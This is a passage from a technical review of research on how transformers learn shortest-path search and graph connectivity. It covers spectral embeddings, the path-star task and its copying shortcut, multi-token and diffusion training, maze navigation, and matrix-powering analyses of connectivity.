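1. Compute the spectral embedding of the line graph, so that every edge has coordinates.
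2. Collect the edges at the current node and the edges at the goal.
3. Measure the straight-line distance from each edge in the first group to each edge in the second.
4. Find the pair with the smallest distance, and move along the edge in that pair that touches the current node.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the current node is the goal.

On the five-node graph with start A and goal E, the only edge at the goal is D–E, at −0.653.

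| Current node | Distances to D–E | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| A | A–B 1.114, A–C 0.898 | C |
| C | A–C 0.898, B–C 0.898, C–D 0.162 | D |
| D | C–D 0.162, D–E 0 | E |

The resulting route is A, C, D, E, which is the shortest path. The first step goes to C rather than B, which also leads to the goal but by a longer route.

SLN found the shortest path in 99.32% of test problems, almost the same as the network's 99.42%. For about 80% of graphs, the Fiedler vector was enough. For the others, the team raised the number of coordinates until the method succeeded, apparently by checking its output against the known answer. The 99.32% therefore seems to measure how often at least one number of coordinates works. A network without access to the correct answer could not choose the number this way.

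The number matters because extra coordinates can also do harm. If SLN used every eigenvector except the one it always skips, the squared distance between two different edges would be

$$2 - \frac{(\sqrt{d_i} - \sqrt{d_j})^2}{\sum_m d_m}$$

which depends only on how many other edges each edge touches. The embedding would no longer contain any information about which edges are near each other.

### How closely do the network and the method match?

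Cohen and colleagues compared the network's vectors with the spectral embedding by measuring the distance between every pair of edges in both spaces. They first reduced the vectors to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Over 10,000 problems, the cosine similarity between the two sets of distances (1 is a perfect match) reached 0.928, 0.907 and 0.909 for the networks with one, two and four heads, and 0.826 for the network with eight. The first three matched best with four components and four eigenvectors. In a separate check on the four-head network, the correlation between the two kinds of distance was 0.92.

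These figures are high, but any reasonable map of a graph places edges that are few steps apart close together. The network might store something closer to a plain count of steps, which would also correlate with the spectral distances. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison with step counts, which would help to distinguish the two.

The figures are also averages over 100 reorderings of each prompt. A marker has access only to what comes before it, so the marker after the first edge has no information about the rest of the graph. The match is presumably worse in a single run, which is all the network has to work with. It is unclear how one layer could compute anything close to an eigenvector. *Rotary Position Encodings for Graphs* (2025) shows that spectral coordinates can help transformers predict shortest-path distances, but the researchers supplied the coordinates instead of having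 the transformers compute them.

Cohen and colleagues expected networks with fewer than 45 numbers per vector to fail on ten-node graphs, because these graphs have up to 45 edges and the Laplacian has a row for each edge. Networks with 64 or more numbers per vector learned the task, while one with 32 did not. The smaller network did learn when the graphs had at most 15 or 25 edges, but failed when the maximum was 35.

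The prediction was correct, but that isn't strong evidence for SLN. A network may need enough space to distinguish 45 edges regardless of how it uses them. And if four coordinates describe the embedding best, it isn't clear why the network would need space for the whole Laplacian.

The team did not change the marker vectors to see whether the route changed, so the causal part of the account is untested. One could test it by moving an edge's vector towards those of the goal's edges in the four main components and checking whether the network becomes more likely to choose that edge. Similar overall accuracy is weak evidence for the account, since two methods can both be right 99% of the time and fail on entirely different graphs.

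The network's errors are loosely consistent with the idea that it measures distance. When the network had less than an 80% chance of producing a shortest path, the graph usually contained many paths only slightly longer than the shortest, and the network gave some of them substantial probability. Approximate distances would cause such errors, but so would almost any imprecise method, including an imperfect search.

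### Distances stored in the weights

Khona and colleagues trained each network on a single directed graph of 200 nodes with no loops. In one version, each node had a 5% chance of an edge to each later node. In the other, the nodes formed ten layers of 20, and edges ran only from one layer to the next. The training data included every edge, along with longer paths between a sample of the connected pairs. They then tested the network on pairs it had not trained on. Because the graph never changes, the network can learn the distances during training instead of computing them for each prompt.

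To study the mechanism, they reduced the network to a single attention head in a single layer, with no feed-forward network. The head attended mainly to the goal and the current node. They then wrote a simpler rule with the network's own weights:

$$\text{next node} = \arg\max_x \; e_x \cdot (v_{\text{goal}} + v_{\text{current}})$$

Here $e_x$ is the embedding of a possible next node $x$, and $v_{\text{goal}}$ and $v_{\text{current}}$ are the vectors that the head copies from the goal and the current node. The rule picks the node with the highest total. The researchers interpret the part from the current node as favouring its children, and the part from the goal as favouring nodes near the goal.

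On 500 new pairs, the rule was right 99.8% of the time and the full network 99.6%. On 2,000 pairs, the two produced the same path more than 75% of the time. The product of $v_{\text{goal}}$ and $e_x$ was also smaller when the paths from $x$ to the goal were longer on average. This can explain why the networks tended to produce paths shorter than the average true path, even though they were trained on paths chosen at random from all those available.

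This is better evidence than a separately designed method with similar accuracy would be, because the rule uses the network's weights and mostly produces the same routes as the network. But it doesn't prove that the network stores distance. The same product might reflect how often a node appeared on training paths to the goal, and nearby nodes would usually appear more often.

The embedding also needs enough dimensions. At about 20 dimensions, the one-layer network quite abruptly began to find routes for all new pairs. Geometry gives a general reason to expect a minimum. If six nodes surround a hub in a plane, two of them are at most 60 degrees apart as seen from the hub. From at least one of those two, moving to the hub doesn't reduce the straight-line distance to the other, so a rule that requires every step to reduce that distance gets stuck. The network compares products instead of straight-line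 distances, so this argument doesn't give its exact minimum.

### Steering a route with example paths

In a second experiment, Khona and colleagues tested whether example paths in the prompt could change the model's route. They built ten graphs of 100 nodes each. For each prompt, they joined several of these graphs into a different chain by adding an edge from the end of one graph to the beginning of the next. The prompt contained example paths that each crossed one of the added edges, followed by a start node in the first graph and a goal node in the last.

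The network followed the chain of graphs in the examples, even when it had not trained on graphs in that order. Its attention suggested that it treated the nodes across the extra edges as intermediate goals, although the researchers call this analysis preliminary. If so, the network could use its stored distances within each graph and take the connections between graphs from the prompt.

The network failed once the chain was longer than any in training. When the prompt contained examples of two different chains to the same goal, it usually followed the one that came first.

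### Where the geometry misleads

SLN can fail on a tree with just eight nodes if it uses only the Fiedler vector. In one such tree, a hub H has two short arms, H–P–Q and H–R–T, and a longer arm, H–U–V–W. The correct route from the start P to the goal T is P, H, R, T.

| Edges | Coordinate |
|---|---|
| H–P and H–R | 0.303 |
| P–Q and R–T | 0.240 |
| H–U | −0.058 |
| U–V | −0.599 |
| V–W | −0.582 |

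The Fiedler vector separates the long arm from the two short ones and gives matching edges of the short arms the same coordinate. At P, the edge to the dead end Q is therefore at distance 0 from the goal's edge, while the edge to H is at distance 0.062, so SLN moves to Q. From there it can only go back to P, where it chooses Q again.

A second coordinate fixes this, because the next eigenvector separates the two short arms. The distance from R–T to P–Q becomes 1.130, and the distance to H–P only 0.992. SLN also finds the route with three coordinates, but with four it turns towards Q again, because the distance to H–P has grown to about 1.36 while the distance to P–Q is still 1.130. If the hub has several more long arms, SLN needs more coordinates to find the route, because the first few eigenvectors separate the long arms and leave P–Q and R–T with identical coordinates.

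An older method does not have this problem. Steinerberger (2020), in *A Spectral Approach to the Shortest Path Problem*, gives each node a single number $f$, which is 0 at the goal and otherwise makes

$$\frac{\sum_{(a,b)} (f(a) - f(b))^2}{\sum_a f(a)^2}$$

as small as possible, where the upper sum runs over the edges. At each node, the path continues to the neighbour with the smallest value. Steinerberger proved that this always reaches the goal, and that it finds the shortest path on every tree. Unlike the coordinates in SLN, the values are recomputed for each goal.

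On graphs with loops, Steinerberger's method can still take detours. In the paper's worst example, it takes 22 steps when 17 would be enough, but for a random pair of nodes in that graph, its path is on average only 0.08 steps longer than the shortest one.

Yancey and Yancey (2020), in *Remarks on the Spectral Approach to Finding Short Paths*, proved that the detours can be arbitrarily long. In one of their constructions, a single edge and many separate chains, all the same length, join nodes u and v. From a node next to v on one of the chains, u is two steps away through v. With enough chains, the method instead follows the chain all the way to u in the other direction, because the single edge has too little influence on the values.

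Their proof doesn't cover SLN, but SLN also has trouble with a small version of the graph. This version has two chains of four edges and the direct edge u–v. The first two coordinates put the eight chain edges on a circle and the direct edge at its centre. Suppose the goal is u and the current node is next to v on either chain. The edge to v and the edge away from v are then both at distance 0.5 from the direct edge. No other pair is closer, so SLN has no basis for choosing between the two-edge path through v and the three-edge path along the chain. A third coordinate breaks the tie in favour of the shorter path.

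Larger graphs could bring a different problem. *A Tractable Approach to Finding Closest Truncated-commute-time Neighbors in Large Graphs* (2012) describes a related embedding, in which the squared distance between two nodes equals the average time a random walk takes to go from one to the other and back. *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading* (von Luxburg and Radl, 2010) proves that as many kinds of graph grow, this time comes to depend only on the degrees of the two nodes. SLN weights its coordinates differently and usually uses only a few, so it may hold up better, but results on ten nodes can't show whether it does.

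### Is greedy movement a kind of search?

By the definition used here, SLN is closer to a shortcut than to search, because it picks an edge based on its coordinates without checking that the edge leads to the goal. It can therefore choose a dead end with high confidence, as it does in the eight-node tree.

But this shortcut is unusual because each coordinate depends on the whole graph. Adding an edge far from the start can change the first step, which would not happen with a rule that counts a node's children. Changing the goal usually changes SLN's answer too, so the simple test that exposes cruder rules would not detect it. Computing the coordinates might also involve something like following edges, since a standard way to find such eigenvectors is to repeatedly average each edge's value with its neighbours' values. Most of the computation would then happen before the method considers any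 particular route.

The one-layer network of Khona and colleagues is easier to classify. It adds two stored vectors and picks the best match, so it does not search when it answers, regardless of how training produced those vectors.

The question remains open for the networks of Cohen and colleagues until someone tests whether they fail on graphs where distances in the embedding lead to a wrong turn. The eight-node tree would be a useful test for the existing networks, because SLN takes the wrong turn there with four coordinates, the number that best matches most of them. Comparing errors across many graphs would be more convincing. If the networks use a spectral embedding, they should take the same wrong turns on the same graphs as SLN with a fixed number of coordinates.

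## Why does next-token training fail on a star-shaped graph?

The two-layer networks of Cohen and colleagues found the shortest path in more than 99% of new graphs, but much larger networks do no better than guessing on the path-star graph, which looks easier. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed this graph as a minimal test of looking ahead. It is the star graph that Saparov and colleagues also used, in which chains of equal length meet at the start. The network only has to pick the chain that ends at the goal.

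This example has five chains of five nodes (counting the centre in each), which makes 21 nodes and 20 edges:

- 17 → 62 → 8 → 91 → 35
- 17 → 4 → 77 → 23 → 50
- 17 → 88 → 31 → 12 → 69
- 17 → 26 → 55 → 3 → 94
- 17 → 70 → 19 → 46 → 81

The prompt lists the 20 edges in random order, then the start, 17, and the goal, 69. A person can solve this almost at once by working back from the goal. The edge that ends in 69 starts at 12, the edge that ends in 12 starts at 31, and the edge that ends in 31 starts at 88. Since 88 is a neighbour of 17, it is the first step. This takes only three lookups and doesn't require following any of the other four chains.

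On a star-shaped graph with five arms, counting edges doesn't help a network pick the right first node, and guessing is right one time in five. A network that does clearly better than that on new graphs must have connected the first node with the goal.

### What the correct prefix gives away

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing. In training, the network predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even where its own output would have been different. For the example, this produces four predictions:

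| Path so far | Node to predict | Edges leaving the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 88 | Five |
| 17, 88 | 31 | One |
| 17, 88, 31 | 12 | One |
| 17, 88, 31, 12 | 69 | One |

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this leads to failure in four steps:

1. The network can predict 31, 12 and 69 with one simple rule: find the edge that starts at the last node and copy its other end. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.
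2. The rule takes a single lookup, so training finds it quickly. Once the later nodes are right, they produce almost no error and so have almost no further effect on the weights.
3. Only the first node is left to learn from. The network can learn to output some neighbour of the start, but to do better it has to trace the chain.
4. Tracing works only if every lookup in the sequence is right. If one is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so training has no partial success to build on.

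The copying rule and a random choice among the start node's neighbours remove more than 90% of the error before the network has traced any path, which leaves little signal for learning to trace one. A network that guesses among 100 node names has an error of ln 100, or about 4.6, on each node, which adds up to 18.4 for the four predictions. With the copying rule and a random choice among the five neighbours, the total error is only ln 5, or about 1.6.

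The network needed the lost signal because the later nodes, read backwards, are the steps of the solution. Predicting them without the copying rule would have taught the network to trace the chain one lookup at a time.

The fourth step is the least certain. If training has to pick the right operation from a set $\mathcal{C}$ for each of $l$ lookups, there are $|\mathcal{C}|^l$ combinations, or 1,000 for ten operations and three lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the number falls to $|\mathcal{C}|$ if the network is biased towards using the same operation every time, and that parallel solutions could make the task easier. They describe their argument as conceptual and empirical, and don't claim to have formally proved that ordinary training must fail.

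### Accuracy falls to one in the number of chains

The experiments tested three networks. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large is a 36-layer transformer already trained on text, and Mamba is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Each experiment used 200,000 training graphs of a single shape and tested on new graphs of the same shape, so the failure can't be explained by test graphs having longer or more chains than the training graphs. The table shows the percentage of test graphs for which the network wrote the whole path correctly. Chain lengths include the centre.

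| Training | Network | 2 chains of 5 | 2 chains of 20 | 5 chains of 5 | 10 chains of 5 | 20 chains of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Random choice of chain) | | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Next-token | GPT-Mini | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Next-token | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Next-token | Mamba | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Reversed path | GPT-Mini | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
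| Reversed path | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Reversed path | Mamba | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| No correct prefix | GPT-Mini | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No correct prefix | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| No correct prefix | Mamba | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On graphs with up to ten chains, accuracy after next-token training is within two percentage points of random guessing. The results for 20 chains are less informative because the networks had trouble fitting even the training examples.

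To check whether the networks used the copying rule, the researchers replaced the correct first node with a random neighbour of the centre. In the example, the network would be given 26 instead of 88. On graphs with up to ten chains, the networks followed the wrong chain to its end in 96% to 100% of cases, whatever the goal was.

GPT-Mini makes its one serious error at the first step. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, it finished the path almost perfectly, even on chains of 40 nodes. This failure is therefore different from the build-up of small errors as a model writes, which is a more familiar criticism of language models.

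They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, which removes the later nodes and therefore the copying rule. Accuracy stayed at chance, with 18.9% for five chains, so the copying rule does not seem to block a solution the network would otherwise find. The first node alone is too little to learn from, and it is all the network has left to learn from once it uses the copying rule.

Reversing the path removes the difficulty. The network now writes 69, 12, 31, 88 and 17, and finding each node takes one lookup. A two-layer network could write the path from the goal upwards on Maltoni and Ferrara's trees for the same reason.

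The other remedy keeps the original order but replaces the correct path in the input with identical dummy tokens, in both training and testing. The network can no longer copy 12 from the edge that starts at 31, because a dummy token has replaced the 31 in the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this teacherless training. It worked well for GPT-2 Large on several graphs, but most of the other runs failed to fit the training data. On five chains, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes closer to the goal first, as one would expect if it was building the backward trace one lookup at a time.

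Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends well beyond graphs, though they did not test this. For example, a writer has to plan a plot twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it, but a model trained on finished novels could learn to predict each twist from the preceding text without learning to plan one.

### Unlearnable or over-supervised?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) confirmed the basic result with a six-layer transformer and then looked for changes that would make the task learnable. The table gives the percentage of training runs, usually out of 11, that succeeded on chains of five nodes.

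| Set-up | 2 chains | 3 chains | 4 chains | 5 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training, edges shuffled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token training, each chain's edges kept together in order | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| The same, with start and goal before the edge list | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Masked training, reading in both directions, edges shuffled | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with each graph repeated for a second goal | 100 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
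| The same, with more layers | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

The perfect scores in the third row are weak evidence of search, because if a chain's edges stay together, the network can find the goal in the list and look back a fixed number of places to the first node. With shuffled edges, putting the start and goal first made no difference.

In the last three rows, every position can read the whole input, and the network learns to fill in randomly hidden nodes of the path. Repeating a graph with another goal helps because it shows that the answer depends on the goal. Without this repetition, the training set almost never contains the same graph twice, and the network can learn accidental links between node names and answers.

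These rows change both the training method and what each position can read, so they don't isolate the cause. Another result challenges Bachmann and Nagarajan more directly. A network that read the edge list in both directions but wrote the path with ordinary teacher forcing learned the task with three chains in at most 45% of runs, even though the copying rule was available throughout.

Frydenlund's follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, goes back to transformers in which each position reads only earlier tokens. These had eight layers and trained on newly generated graphs, 100 million in all. With standard training they still failed on nine-node graphs, but several separate changes made small graphs learnable:

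| Change in training | On the example graph | Does the copying rule still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or replace some earlier nodes of the path | Predict 12 with 31 hidden | Not after a hidden or false node |
| Rank all the remaining nodes of the path | After 17, rank 88, 31, 12 and 69 in that order | Only for the next node |
| Let any node on the chain be the goal | Use 31 or 12 as the goal instead of 69 | Yes |
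| Mix chains of different lengths | Include graphs with shorter chains | Yes |
| Train on lopsided trees, then test on chains | Add forks along the correct route | Only in part |

According to the paper, each change adds easier versions of the same problem. To find the first step, 88, the network needs one lookup if the goal is 31, two if it is 12, and three if it is 69. Xu and colleagues see this kind of curriculum in the balanced graphs. The curriculum also works when the copying rule remains available, so the rule can't be the whole cause of the failure.

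On this account, the task is over-supervised. The correct prefix gives the model extra help, but it also means that most of the training signal trains the model to copy. Frydenlund calls this adulteration. The same explanation fits Saparov and colleagues' networks, which mastered star graphs, because their training graphs varied in length.

One negative result also casts doubt on whether planning is the difficulty. Frydenlund had networks write the first and last node of every chain as pairs before giving the path. The networks did not have to choose between chains, since they had to pair the ends of all of them, but only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Most networks identified the first nodes and the last nodes correctly but could not match them, which suggests that the hard part is following a chain through a shuffled list.

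All of these changes worked less well on larger graphs, although Frydenlund tested only up to five chains and 15 nodes per chain. Results also depended on the set-up. Letting any node be the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs when the set-up was close to the original, with a fixed training set, 100 node names, and the start and goal after the edge list.

Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer that learned to look three steps ahead. This conflicts less than they suggest with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024. A three-step graph has chains of four nodes, as counted here, and Bachmann and Nagarajan tested only longer chains. Xu and colleagues' network also failed on chains of five nodes.

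GPT-5.4 reached seven steps with example problems in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off. The criterion is lenient, since a model passes if its accuracy is detectably above chance for at least one number of chains.

### Predicting several steps in a maze

The training objective also makes a large difference on mazes. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte and colleagues hid a random share of the tokens and trained the network to predict them from the rest. The share varied from 0 to 100%, so the network had to predict nodes at many distances, both forwards and backwards. At test time, the network still generated the route one token at a time.

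The networks had 8 million parameters and trained on 100,000 mazes of each size, generated with the depth-first method described earlier. The table shows the percentage of new mazes for which they produced the exact shortest route.

| Training | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| Multi-step | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |

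On 10×10 mazes, multi-step training needed only 25,000 examples for a perfect score. The next-token network fitted its training mazes faster but failed on more than half of the new ones.

On another set of 30×30 mazes, with randomly placed walls, the multi-step network solved 85.5%. In earlier work by Lehnert and colleagues, a next-token network with 175 million parameters solved 19.3%, or 70.2% when its training included the steps of a search algorithm.

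The comparison is imperfect because the multi-step network had a separate part that read the maze in both directions, while the next-token network on the depth-first mazes did not. Nolte and colleagues tried the two-part design with next-token training on 10×10 mazes and it did worse, so the design alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The multi-step score also depended heavily on numerical precision, rising from 40% to 93.8% on 30×30 mazes when the position codes were stored with 32 bits instead of 16.

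Next-token training also fails less completely on mazes than on path-star graphs. Stan and Terry, two networks trained by Spies and colleagues, solved about 95% of their smaller mazes. Frydenlund's explanation would predict some success, because a route usually passes several forks, where the previous cell does not determine the next one, and the forks near the goal are easy problems that can prepare the network for the harder ones.

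### A solution that training does not find

Frydenlund showed that transformers, including those that read only earlier tokens, can solve the path-star task. The proof consists of programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some of the programs for networks that read in both directions follow the chains one edge at a time, and another doubles the distance at each step, much like path merging. The program for a network that reads only earlier tokens is more complicated because it needs different rules depending on which of two connecting edges is listed first.

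In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined why training misses such a solution. They gave a transformer extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead, but used only the ordinary next-token output at test time. On two chains of five nodes, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% however much data the model saw. Training the model to predict one more token ahead raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

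The copying rule fails on binary trees with a fork at every step. Next-token training did improve on these trees with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training was still better in most settings, so the extra targets do more than prevent copying.

The mathematical analysis uses a simplified two-layer network and two chains of three nodes, such as 17 → 88 → 69. To find 88, the first layer has to copy the goal, 69, to the last position of the prompt, and the second layer has to find the edge that ends in 69. At the start of training, the second layer averages over all positions. The correct answer, 88, appears in the edge list but never at the position that holds the goal. Next-token training therefore pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal, even though the solution requires that layer to copy it.

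The extra output reads the first layer directly and must predict the token after next, 69. This moves the attention to the goal, and the second layer can then learn to find the edge. The proof assumes that some weights are fixed and that the layers are trained one after the other.

The proof also relies on very short chains, in which the token after next is the goal. Ordinary networks should have little trouble with these. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected them to be easy, and Xu and colleagues left them out because simple matching solves them. The proof shows how next-token training can lead a network away from a solution, but not why ordinary transformers start to fail on longer chains. However, Huang and colleagues report similar backward attention in an eight-layer transformer on five chains of five nodes.

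Predicting more tokens doesn't always help. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested several objectives with an eight-layer transformer on five chains of five nodes. A network with four multi-token outputs failed, and only training on the order of upcoming tokens, an idea close to Frydenlund's ranking, gave perfect accuracy.

Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right, can also avoid the problem. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), standard diffusion models solved nearly all graphs with five chains, while the next-token network solved one in five. The paper finds that the training signal is robust only when tokens are filled in backward from the goal.

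According to these results, the failure comes from the training signal rather than from a limit on what the architecture can compute. Mixing goals or chain lengths can be enough for next-token prediction to teach path-finding on small graphs. The problem changes again when the graph is stored in the network's weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports success on a large path-star graph that a network has memorised.

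Architecture still affects how much signal a network needs, since networks that read in both directions succeed. No one has fully explained why the first node is so hard to learn by itself. One conjecture is that the answer depends too heavily on a single token, the goal. Transformers are known to have trouble with a similar dependence in parity, the task of deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones, where changing any one item changes the answer. Frydenlund found little support for the conjecture but could not rule it out.

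## How do the training examples decide between an algorithm and a shortcut?

The path-star experiments kept the graphs the same shape and changed what the network had to predict. Saparov and colleagues instead kept the prediction task the same and changed only the graphs. They found that the same network learned to search when trained on balanced graphs but not when trained on naïve ones, where long lookaheads are very rare. This suggests that networks need harder training graphs to learn to search.

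In *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their transformers learned a general method only after the team removed the hardest graphs from training. Ye and colleagues presented a revised version at the ICML conference in 2026 under the title given earlier, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*.

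### Nearly perfect on random graphs, near zero on two chains

The task is simpler than path-finding because the network doesn't have to output a path. It receives an undirected graph and predicts, for every pair of nodes, whether any path connects them. The input is a table with one row and one column per node and a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes. Each row is one token, and every token can attend to all the others.

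The training graphs have 20 nodes, and each of the 190 possible edges appears with probability 0.08, so a graph has about 15 edges on average. The team trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on a billion of these graphs, using each graph once. There are more than $10^{57}$ possible graphs, so the networks could not have memorised more than a tiny fraction of them.

Ye and colleagues count a graph as correct only if the network is right about every pair of nodes. By this measure, the networks were almost perfect on new random graphs. The team then tested them on graphs made of either two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques. (In a clique, every node has an edge to every other node.) Accuracy fell to nearly zero on both. The team tried many other training settings and added layers, but none of the resulting networks generalised.

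The failure on cliques is striking because any two connected nodes there share an edge, so the network could solve the task by copying the input table to the output.

A rule based on node degree would fail in this way. Every node in the clique graphs has nine edges, and every node in the chain graphs has two, except at the ends. The rule would therefore give the same answer whether two nodes were in the same clique or in different ones. Degrees are quite informative on sparse random graphs, though, because on average about four of the 20 nodes have no edges and so can't be reached, while nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large cluster.

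### Finding connections by multiplying a matrix

There is also an exact method, which uses the input table as a matrix. Take a chain of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, and put a 1 on the diagonal for each node, as if every node had an edge to itself. The matrix and its next two powers are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix} \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2&1&0\\ 2&3&2&1\\ 1&2&3&2\\ 0&1&2&2 \end{pmatrix} \quad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 4&5&3&1\\ 5&7&6&3\\ 3&6&7&5\\ 1&3&5&4 \end{pmatrix}$$

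The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $A^k$ is the number of ways to go from node $i$ to node $j$ in $k$ steps, where staying at a node counts as a step. The top right entry, for nodes 1 and 4, is 0 in $A$ and $A^2$ because the two nodes are three edges apart. In $A^3$ it is 1, for the single route through 2 and 3. If the graph had a fifth node with no edges, its entries with the other four would be 0 in every power. Two nodes are therefore connected if their entry is positive in a high enough power of $A$, and not connected if it is 0.

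To analyse how a transformer could do this, Ye and colleagues used a simplified version called the disentangled transformer. Each layer appends its output as new columns instead of adding it to the existing vector, so nothing gets mixed up or overwritten. There are no feed-forward networks, and attention sets negative scores to zero (an operation called ReLU) instead of turning the scores into weights that sum to one. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the vectors start as $h_0 = [I, A]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and layer $\ell$ computes

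$$h_\ell = \left[\, h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(h_{\ell-1} W_\ell h_{\ell-1}^{\top}\right) h_{\ell-1} \right]$$

The learned weights are in $W_\ell$. At the end, the network adds up all the $n \times n$ blocks it has collected and predicts a connection wherever the total is positive.

Suppose that $W_1$ is the identity matrix. The first layer then works in two steps:

1. It compares every pair of rows, which gives $h_0 h_0^{\top} = I + A^2$. Two nodes match if they are at most two edges apart.
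2. It uses these matches to copy information between rows. Multiplying by $[I, A]$ produces the blocks $I + A^2$ and $A + A^3$.

On the four-node chain, nodes 1 and 3 match because both have node 2 as a neighbour. Copying node 3's row into node 1's row then shows that node 1 can reach node 4. The second layer does the same with $A^3$ in place of $A$ and produces $A^9$, so the reach triples with every layer.

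Path merging only doubles the reach, because a node can read only from nodes already in its set. In matrix powering, two nodes match if their sets overlap, which can happen at up to twice the distance each set covers. Copying the other node's set then adds that distance again, so the reach triples.

### How far a network of given depth can reach

The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance, counted in edges, between any two connected nodes. Ye and colleagues prove that a disentangled transformer with $L$ layers can give correct answers for every graph with a diameter of up to $3^L$, which they call its capacity. The capacity is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. A ten-node chain has a diameter of 9, so a two-layer network could in principle have solved the chains that the trained networks got wrong.

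They also prove that the limit is exact if the weights are not negative and the graphs have at least $\frac{7}{3} \cdot 3^L + 2$ nodes, which is 23 for two layers and 65 for three. Every such network then fails on at least one graph whose diameter exceeds the limit. The 20-node graphs are slightly too small for this guarantee.

Trained networks come close to the predicted limit even without the restriction on the weights. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers on 24-node graphs and three-layer ones on 64-node graphs. On new graphs, the two-layer networks were more than 99% accurate for pairs up to 9 edges apart, and the three-layer networks for pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable for pairs farther apart. The standard two-layer transformers also became unreliable beyond nine edges.

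This is good evidence of a depth limit, but it doesn't show that the networks find connections by matrix powering alone. Only connected pairs have a distance, so a network that predicts "connected" too often scores no worse on this measure. The standard transformers that reach nine edges here also failed on the chains and cliques.

### The degree shortcut inside the weights

The correct answer does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer treats all node numbers alike, and no weight is negative, then each $n \times n$ block of $W_\ell$ has the form

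$$a\,I + b\,J$$

where $J$ is a matrix filled with ones and $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Renumbering the nodes must leave the block unchanged, which is possible only if all the diagonal entries are equal and all the others are equal.

When a layer compares the rows $x$ and $y$ of two nodes, such a block gives them the score

$$a \sum_k x_k y_k \;+\; b \left(\sum_k x_k\right)\left(\sum_k y_k\right)$$

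If $x$ and $y$ are rows of $A$, the first sum counts the neighbours the two nodes share. This is the algorithmic part, and repeating it over several layers produces the powers of $A$. The second term, the heuristic part, multiplies the nodes' degrees and is positive for every pair of nodes in the graph, connected or not.

The next table adds a separate pair of nodes, 5–6, to the four-node chain. It compares the entries of $A^3$, which one layer can compute, with the product of the degrees. Each degree counts the node's extra edge to itself.

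| Nodes | Connected? | Entry in $A^3$ | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Yes | 3 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| 2 and 5 | No | 0 | 6 |
| 1 and 5 | No | 0 | 4 |

The entries of $A^3$ are positive for exactly the connected pairs. No threshold on the product of degrees separates connected from unconnected pairs, because each value occurs once in each group.

In deeper layers, the heuristic part can also use the number of walks of a given length that start at each node. This still doesn't help with two identical chains, because each node has a counterpart on the other chain with the same counts.

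Ye and colleagues checked the split in trained disentangled transformers with one, two and three layers. They started from random weights and did not impose the form $aI + bJ$, but the trained weights came close to it.

### Why graphs beyond capacity favour the shortcut

Whether training raises or lowers $b$ depends on the balance between two sums, averaged over the training graphs:

$$\sum_{\text{unconnected pairs}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected pairs}} \frac{1 - \phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\, D_{ij}$$

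Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the network's estimated probability that nodes $i$ and $j$ are connected, and $D_{ij}$ is how much the pair's score rises when $b$ increases. Training lowers $b$ if the result is positive and raises it if the result is negative.

Early in training, the network scores most connected pairs too low, so the second sum is large and $b$ grows. The algorithmic part also grows, because it too raises the scores of connected pairs. In the one-layer experiments, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps.

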